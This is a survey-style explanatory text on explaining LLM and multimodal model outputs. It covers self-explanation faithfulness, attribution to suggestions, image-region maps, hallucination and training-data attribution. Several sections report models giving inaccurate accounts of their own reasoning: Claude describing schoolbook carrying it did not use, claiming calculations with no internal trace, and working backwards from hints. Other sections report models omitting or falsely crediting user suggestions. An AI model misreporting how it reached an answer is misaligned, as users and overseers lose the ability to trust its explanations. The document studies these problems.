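An explanation can help for reasons that have nothing to do with self-knowledge. A statement that exercise-related chest pain points to heart disease is useful in predicting many models' diagnoses. Mayne and colleagues therefore replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had made the same decision:

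| Model family | Gain from its own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Around nine-tenths of the gain from explanations remained when another model wrote them. The predictors therefore benefited mostly from a sensible argument for the decision, which any capable model could supply. Mayne and colleagues emphasise that a model's own explanations were still better in every model family, and they take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge.

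The small remaining advantage doesn't necessarily contradict the negative result from Karvonen and colleagues, because the experiments were quite different. Karvonen and colleagues tested two small models on yes-or-no predictions after special training, while Mayne and colleagues tested the written explanations of much stronger models without such training. A model's explanations may also tend to emphasize the same details that influence its decisions, which would help predictors even if the model couldn't observe its own reasoning.

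For 5% to 15% of the predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to either drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It drove straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. A reader who relied on that principle would have expected it to drive straight on again when the researchers swapped the men and the women, but it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

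### How Claude adds 36 and 59

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

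Researchers traced the features that were active when the model wrote the answer, using the same method as for the question about Michael Batkin. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total, activating a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. An estimate in the low nineties and a last digit of 5 together gave 95. The trace showed no carrying of a 1.

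Anthropic's explanation is that the model learned to describe addition by imitating people's descriptions, but had to develop its own internal method for adding numbers. It may therefore have no access to that method when it describes what it did.

Changing the numbers would not expose the false explanation. The schoolbook method gives 95, and it gives the right answer to every other sum too, so a reader who believes the explanation will predict the model's answers correctly as long as the model adds correctly. The reader could discover that the explanation is false only by finding a sum where the two methods give different results, or by looking inside the model.

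Claude's written reasoning sometimes matches its internal activity. When it needed the square root of 0.64, features for the square root of 64 were active, as its chain of thought implied. On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards, choosing steps that would lead to that answer. These are single examples, so they don't show how often each behavior occurs.

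### Training a model to name what it used

People may well want to know whether a model is just repeating their own suggestion, even if most don't need to know how it adds two numbers. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can report relying on a suggestion. The researchers added suggestions to factual questions, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure", and told the models to end with a line naming any supplied information their answer depended on, or "none".

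To check that line, the researchers removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. If the model had originally given the suggested answer but now gave it at most once, the suggestion had changed the answer, and the line should name the suggestion. The line should say "none" if the model still gave it at least three times, or if it hadn't given the suggested answer originally. The researchers left out cases where the model gave the answer exactly twice without the suggestion.

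They scored the models by balanced accuracy, which gives omissions and false credits equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\tfrac12\bigl[P(\text{named}\mid\text{changed answer})+P(\text{not named}\mid\text{did not change answer})\bigr]$$

A model that always names the suggestion, never names it, or decides at random scores 0.50. Eleven leading commercial models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows five of them, along with a small open model before and after the training that Zhou and colleagues developed.

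| Model | Named suggestions that changed the answer | Named suggestions that did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

Even GPT-5.5's score of 0.66 is less useful than it looks, because users' suggestions rarely change the answers of strong models. They changed GPT-5.5's answer in only 270 of about 3,400 cases. The model credited the user's suggestion in 55% of those cases, but also in roughly 23% of the rest, so when it credits the user, it is right only about one time in six.

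The training method, CREDIT, takes a model's own responses and keeps the reasoning and the answer, but replaces the last line with the correct one according to the removal test. It then trains the model on the result. This requires no human labels. The training data covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from tools such as web search, and answers from another AI.

Zhou and colleagues compared CREDIT with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B, using user suggestions for 105 trivia questions:

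| Method | Balanced accuracy of the last line |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.49 |
| Instruction to name only information that changed the answer | 0.51 |
| Training to mention the suggestion in the reasoning | 0.50 |
| CREDIT with the last lines shuffled between examples | 0.50 |
| CREDIT | 0.86 |

The shuffled version shows that the model did not improve just by learning to write such a line. Training the reasoning worked in the reasoning, where balanced accuracy was 0.74, but did not affect the last line. This fits Young's finding that hints often appear in the chain of thought but not in the answer.

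CREDIT raised the score of Qwen3-14B from 0.80 to 0.90, although the gain was borderline on such a small test. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.60 to 0.87, and an 8-billion-parameter version improved from 0.62 to 0.85. The models' answers were about as accurate as before.

Assuming that a suggestion mattered whenever the answer agrees with it works almost as well as training. This rule scores between 0.76 and 0.89, depending on the model and the questions, because a model rarely comes up with the user's wrong answer by itself. But when the answer agrees with the suggestion, the rule doesn't separate cases where the suggestion mattered from cases where the model would have given the same answer anyway, so it scores exactly 0.50 on those answers. The three main models scored 0.74 to 0.82 on them after CREDIT, and this comparison is a fairer measure of what the training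 adds.

The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of information. With Qwen3-8B, the score rose by 0.24 for answers hidden in data attached to the question and by 0.11 for users who claimed to be experts. It barely changed for notes in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Training on user suggestions alone made the model worse at reporting other sources, and its score for tool results fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

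Across all these sources, the trained Qwen3-8B was still wrong in about one in six responses. In most of the false credits the researchers examined, the model would have given the same answer without the information. Zhou and colleagues warn that users may take "none" as proof that a model answered from its own knowledge. They also don't claim that the models observe their own reasoning. A model could do well by learning which questions it tends to be unsure about, since a suggestion is most likely to matter on those.

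### Do explanations help people?

Mayne and colleagues used language models to make the predictions. People may benefit less from the explanations, as Hong and Roth (2026) found with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* The volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it.

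The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700 and could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. Nobody saw a question a second time without an explanation, so some of that increase may come from the second look alone.

The participants' written comments show when explanations helped. If GPT-4 had stated a general criterion that also applied to the related question, participants could use it. If the related question changed a condition that the explanation didn't cover, they had to guess. Some people gave up a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail.

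In the same study, explanations helped far more when language models, rather than people, made the predictions. They raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Results from simulated readers, including the positive ones from Mayne and colleagues, are therefore weak evidence that explanations help human readers.

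For most users, deciding whether to believe a model's answer is a more practical problem than predicting its next one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions with the help of a language model. Some of the model's answers were right and some were wrong, and they were shown with or without explanations and links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer but did not describe how the model had reached it.

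Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Without sources, participants who saw an explanation answered correctly 78.2% of the time when the model was right and 17.2% of the time when it was wrong. People who saw explanations were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Sources had a more selective effect, reducing people's reliance on wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

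An explanation would help people most if it were less convincing when the answer is wrong. Language models write fluent reasons whether the answer is right or wrong, so readers can't easily tell which it is unless they check a source or notice a contradiction. A statement such as "I would not have given this answer without your suggestion" might be more useful, because users would learn from it that the model's agreement adds no independent evidence. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether users would act on such a statement.

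### The right to an explanation

EU law entitles some people to an explanation of an automated decision. The EU's Court of Justice set out what this involves in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles such a person to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to what researchers do when they edit a prompt. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.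 For certain high-risk decisions, the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender could not satisfy the court's test just by asking a language model why it had rejected someone, because the model may give a convincing reason that is not the one it actually applied.

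## What changes when images are involved?

When a model describes a photograph, a user may want to know which part of the picture a word came from. Users of models that generate pictures from written prompts may ask which word of the prompt produced an object, or whose photographs and paintings the model learned from.

### How an image becomes tokens

Most models that read images are language models with an added network for processing the image. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) describes the usual design, in which a visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors that come before the vectors for the words of the prompt. Each image vector corresponds to a small square of the image, called a patch, so researchers call these vectors patch tokens. A 336 × 336 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 24 × 24 = 576 patch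 tokens. The language model learns to use them by training on captions and on questions about images. It then writes its answer one token at a time, as a text-only model does.

Deletion methods carry over to images with little change. A program blurs or greys out patches of the image instead of removing words, then measures how the probability of the original answer changes. Kang and colleagues did this with SPEX for a photograph of a dog and a basketball.

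### Why the map for "fork" shows the plate

A single run of the model can also produce a heatmap. To choose its next word, the model compares its current vector with a weight vector for every word in its vocabulary. A program can instead compare the weight vector for "fork" with each patch token and colour the patches that match best.

In *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in maps that highlight the image areas linked to each generated word. When Qwen2-VL-2B wrote a caption that mentioned a plate and then a fork, the map for "fork" also highlighted areas that belonged to "plate". The model writes "fork" partly because of the image and partly because it has just written "plate", and the map mixes these two influences.

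Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), subtracts the maps of the earlier words:

$$\bar A_i=\Bigl[\mathcal D\Bigl(A_i-s\sum_{k<i}\frac{r_{ik}}{\sum_j r_{ij}}\,A_k\Bigr)\Bigr]_+$$

A_i is the original map for word i, and r_ik measures how closely an earlier word k is related to word i, so "plate" counts for more than "the". The factor s scales the combined map of the earlier words to match A_i as closely as possible. D smooths out isolated bright patches, and the outer brackets set negative values to zero.

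Li and colleagues scored the maps by their overlap with human-drawn object outlines, and TAM improved this score by 5.45% to 11.0% across seven models. They acknowledge that overlap measures plausibility, not faithfulness. They rejected deletion tests because the model writes different text when the image changes.

### Searching for the regions behind a word

Holding the text fixed avoids that problem, just as it does with the log-probability scalarizer. EAGLE, the method that Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) present in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, works this way. It divides the image into 64 irregular regions, and the user picks one or more words of the answer. EAGLE then scores a set of regions S, taken from the full set V:

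$$F(S)=\sum_i P(y_i\mid S,x,y_{<i})+\sum_i\bigl[1-P(y_i\mid V\setminus S,x,y_{<i})\bigr]$$

Here x is the prompt, y_i is a chosen token and y_<i is the text before it. The first sum is high if the regions in S are enough to make the chosen tokens likely, and the second is high if the tokens become unlikely without those regions. For example, "cat" might have a probability of 0.8 when the model receives only the region with the cat's head, and 0.3 when it receives everything else. That region scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. If "cat" has a probability of 0.2 when the model receives only a piece of wall, and 0.9 when it receives everything else, the wall scores 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

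EAGLE keeps the best region, tries adding each of the other 63, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all 64 regions. This takes 64 + 63 + … + 1 = 2,080 trials.

The ranking also helps to separate the image's effect from that of the earlier words. EAGLE shows the model the regions in order, adding one at a time, and calculates

$$I=\sum_{r}\bigl(p_r-\min_j p_j\bigr)$$

where p_r is the word's probability with the first r regions. If the probability of "of" in "a slice of cake" stays at 0.95 throughout, its score is zero, so the text alone accounts for it. A score based only on the full image and no image could miss some effects, because the probability may rise and then fall as regions appear.

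Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on object words in captions for COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. Insertion is the word's average probability as the top regions are added (higher is better), and deletion is its average probability as they are removed (lower is better). IGOS++ is a gradient-based method.

| Model | Method | Insertion | Deletion | Map's peak inside the object's box | Seconds |
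|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | TAM | 0.39 | 0.42 | 18% | 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | IGOS++ | 0.41 | 0.38 | 66% | 34 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | EAGLE | 0.64 | 0.20 | 81% | 283 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | TAM | 0.58 | 0.32 | 54% | 5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | IGOS++ | 0.48 | 0.35 | 67% | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EAGLE | 0.81 | 0.21 | 78% | 436 |

EAGLE has an advantage on insertion and deletion because its formula rewards nearly the same things those metrics measure. The peak's position is a more independent check, though it again measures plausibility. TAM's poor result on the older LLaVA model suggests that maps from a single run depend heavily on how the model arranges its vectors.

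EAGLE's lead was smaller on MMVP, a set of questions about images, because much of each answer followed from the text. In the deletion test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the answer's tokens still had an average probability of 0.70, compared with 0.37 for tokens that clearly depended on the image.

### A map from yes-or-no questions

Seven minutes per word is too slow for most uses. *AnswerMap* (2026) presents a method that needs only 16 short runs. It cuts the image into eight rows and eight columns, gives the model each strip alone and asks whether it contains the object in question. Each square's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times that for its column. Because the method needs only those probabilities, it also works on some commercial models, including GPT-6-sol.

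With Qwen3-VL-4B, greying out the eighth of the image that AnswerMap ranked highest changed 53% of correct answers to questions about text in photographs. The figure was 49% for occlusion, which hides one square at a time and takes 65 runs, 33% for TAM, 19% for attention weights and 8% for random squares. On three other models, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion was less than one percentage point, so its main advantage is that it needs fewer runs. Nobody has compared it with EAGLE. If an image contains two trucks in different rows and columns, AnswerMap also wrongly highlights the two empty squares where those rows and columns cross.

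### Dividing the credit between image and text

A heatmap shows where in an image the evidence lies, but not how much the image mattered compared with the prompt. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, proposed a measure of this. It calculates a Shapley value φ for every word and every patch, and then the text's share of the total:

$$\text{T-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

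Because the measure uses absolute values, a patch that makes the output less likely also counts as a contribution. Unlike a drop in accuracy, the measure also works when the model's answer is wrong.

The first tests used older models that judge whether a caption fits an image. Text received about 51% of the credit in CLIP, 42% in LXMERT and 56% to 62% in four versions of ALBEF, so the bias differed between models. In 2024, Parcalabescu and Frank extended the measure to models that write text by averaging the contributions over all output tokens. In four models with 7 billion parameters, text received 85% to 97% of the credit for answers to questions about images. Its share fell by 1 to 30 percentage points when the models explained their answers.

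A model may still depend on the image when text has a 90% share of the credit. For example, a model asked "What colour is the car?" might give "red" a probability of 0.9 with both the question and the image, and 0.2 with only the question. Without the question, the probability might be 0, with or without the image, because the model has no reason to name a colour. If the question and the image are treated as one unit each, their Shapley values are 0.55 and 0.35. Text therefore gets 61% of the credit, even though the model would probably get the colour wrong without the image.

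### Objects that are not there

Researchers usually measure invented objects with CHAIR or POPE, both of which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. CHAIR compares the objects in a caption with a list of those in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{captions}}$$

POPE asks questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" and counts how often the model wrongly says yes.

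In *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026), 10.0% of the objects mentioned by LLaVA-1.5 and 14.2% of those mentioned by InstructBLIP, both models from 2023, were not in the image, even with a method that reduces such errors. In the AnswerMap experiments, Qwen3-VL-4B, from 2025, answered yes to 4,006 POPE questions, and 223 of those answers (5.6%) were about absent objects. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a model has more chances to invent objects when it describes a scene freely than when it answers yes-or-no questions.

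### Answers without an image

Some answers to questions about images don't depend on an image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. Leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. Medical answers leaned towards serious illness. For example, Gemini 3 Pro often named urgent conditions such as melanoma or a heart attack when asked for a diagnosis based on a nonexistent image.

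Models often answer questions about images correctly without seeing the images. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the images were removed. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 got 44% right without the images and 62% with them. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat the leading models and human radiologists on new questions from the same benchmark. Models can evidently work out many of the answers from the wording of the questions.

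Despite these results, models may still use images when they have them. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) tested six open models on questions written to require the image. The models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and only 5% to 9% without it.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to training. They compare the best possible model that ignores the image with the best one that uses it. The difference in their average loss is

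$$L_{\text{text only}}-L_{\text{with image}}=I(A;V\mid Q)$$

which is the information that the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. If 95% of the bananas in the training photographs are yellow and the rest are green, a model that never uses the image has an average loss of only 0.20 on questions about their colour. Training therefore gives it little reason to look. Training data also rarely includes blank or mismatched images, so nothing teaches the model to decline.

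Ahmed and colleagues gave ten open models blank images, incorrect images of the expected type and unrelated images. Depending on the model, 45% to 88% of the responses treated the image as if it were the right one. After training that included such images and taught refusal as the correct response, the rate fell to between 3% and 18%. But one model then also declined 3.5% to 25% of questions with a valid image, depending on the training run.

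### Can attribution reveal these errors?

Attribution can show that a word depended on the image, but the word for an invented object may depend on it too. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard in a photograph of a surfboard, and EAGLE, an attribution method, traced the mistake to the surfboard. Across three models, hiding at most 10% of the image regions, selected using EAGLE, corrected about twice as many such errors as the best other method. However, EAGLE can be used to find the cause of an error only after the error has been identified.

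On average, hallucinated words depend less on the image than other words do. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) found this for Qwen2.5-VL-3B in captions of 5,000 photographs. But the difference is too small to identify individual errors. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026), a measure of dependence on the image averaged 0.211 for real content and 0.185 for hallucinated objects. It separated the two with an AUROC of 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5.

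Findings on attention appear to conflict. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is more scattered for objects a model invents than for real ones, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) used a similar pattern to detect invented objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B with an AUROC of 0.77. But *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how attention clustered in an image and whether the answer was right, across 3,090 questions and three open models.

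The two findings concern different errors. Scattered attention may indicate that no region matches an object's name, but a model can also attend to the right region and misread it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to a dog's legs when it miscounted them. Mann and colleagues' questions included counting and spatial relations, where such mistakes are likely. The attended regions still mattered, since hiding the top 30% lowered accuracy by 8 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11 in PaliGemma.

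AnswerMap did somewhat better at detecting invented objects. The highest value in its map separated real from invented objects on POPE with an AUROC of 0.83, and its map of a blank image was completely flat. A simpler way to check whether an answer ignores the image is to ask the same question with a blank or unrelated picture. If the answer stays the same, it may not have come from the image.

### Which words produced which part of a picture?

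Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start from random noise and refine it in many steps until it fits the prompt. Their output is an image, so there are no words to choose as the target of an explanation. If the prompt is "a lighthouse at dusk, as a woodcut", someone may want to explain the lighthouse, the woodcut style or the whole picture. Each target needs a different scalarizer and may be traced to different training images.

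To link the prompt to regions of the picture, researchers use the attention between them. Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, give the formula for DAAM, a common method:

$$M_c=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}A_{t,h}(c)$$

For each word, DAAM averages maps of how strongly each image location attends to that word, across all generation steps and a set of attention heads. The result shows where the model used the word, but not what the picture would look like without it. Generating the picture again from the same noise without the word would test that, although the whole composition might change.

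Maps for a word can also highlight the wrong object. Bilgiç and colleagues describe maps that light up a dog when the word is "cat". Their explanation is that the vectors for related words overlap. If a map depends linearly on the word's vector, then

$$M_{\text{cat}}=\cos\theta\,M_{\text{dog}}+M_{\text{rest}}$$

where θ is the angle between the two vectors and M_rest comes from the part of "cat" that "dog" doesn't share. For the names of 1,000 kinds of object, the average cosine was 0.59 and none was zero, so some of this leakage is almost unavoidable. Their remedy removes the shared part from the word's vector before drawing the map, but someone has to list the competing words first. The linear formula is also only an approximation for many methods.

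### Which training images shaped a picture?

The ideal test, as for text, is to retrain the model without certain images and see whether it can still produce the picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reverse this to save time. They make the finished model unlearn the generated picture by raising its loss on that picture, while trying to preserve the rest of what it learned. They then look for the training images whose loss has changed most. Like influence functions, this estimates the effect of retraining. When they checked the method by retraining models from scratch without the selected images, it did better than earlier methods.

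The procedure is still slow, because every new picture requires its own round of unlearning. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2025) trains an embedding to approximate the procedure's rankings. Finding influential images then becomes a similarity search, which takes a few seconds even for Stable Diffusion.

Retraining Stable Diffusion to check an attribution result would be very expensive. In *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) instead fine-tuned a pretrained generator on one picture or a small set, then used it to produce new images. The chosen pictures must have influenced these images, so a good attribution method should rank those pictures above the rest of the training data. The same examples can be used to train an embedding to recognise influence, and an embedding tuned on small sets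 of pictures also worked for larger ones.

This test favours methods that can find one strong, recent influence. Thousands of training images may each have a small influence on an ordinary picture from Stable Diffusion, and a method that passes the test could still rank those images badly.

### Copies and styles

Attribution is easier when a generated picture nearly matches a training image. Anyone can compare the two, and a close match in many details is unlikely to be a coincidence. However, removing that training image might not prevent the copy if the training data contains duplicates.

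A style rarely has a single source. The woodcut look of the lighthouse could come from hundreds of prints by many artists, and removing any one from the training data would barely change the output. To measure one artist's influence, a developer would have to remove all of that artist's work and retrain the model. Even then, other people's imitations might preserve the style. A similarity search will find prints that look like the output, but resemblance doesn't show that they influenced it, just as a passage that supports a generated text may not have influenced it.

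### Sound and video

Sound and video add more inputs to which a model's words can be attributed. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, had nine open models write captions for up to 300 videos with sound. Their method, MALT, splits each word's score among the video, the audio, the prompt, the earlier text and a remainder that belongs to none of them.

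Video contributed more than audio overall in every model. Audio mattered more for words that describe a sound, such as "crying", than for words that name its source, such as "baby". Depending on the model, audio outweighed video for 0% to 40% of the sound words and 0% to 16% of the source words. When the researchers paired the sound of one event with video of another, most models relied more on audio than on video for words describing the event in the audio.

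MALT credits the position from which the model reads information, even if that information originated elsewhere. For example, if "baby" follows "crying" in a caption, some of the credit for "baby" may go to the earlier text, although the information in that text came from the sound.

Other researchers have adapted Shapley values to video and music. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) assigns them to video frames, questions and possible answers, and *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (2025) applies MM-SHAP to music. The music version takes absolute values separately for each output token, so a sound's effects don't cancel out when it makes one word more likely and another less likely.
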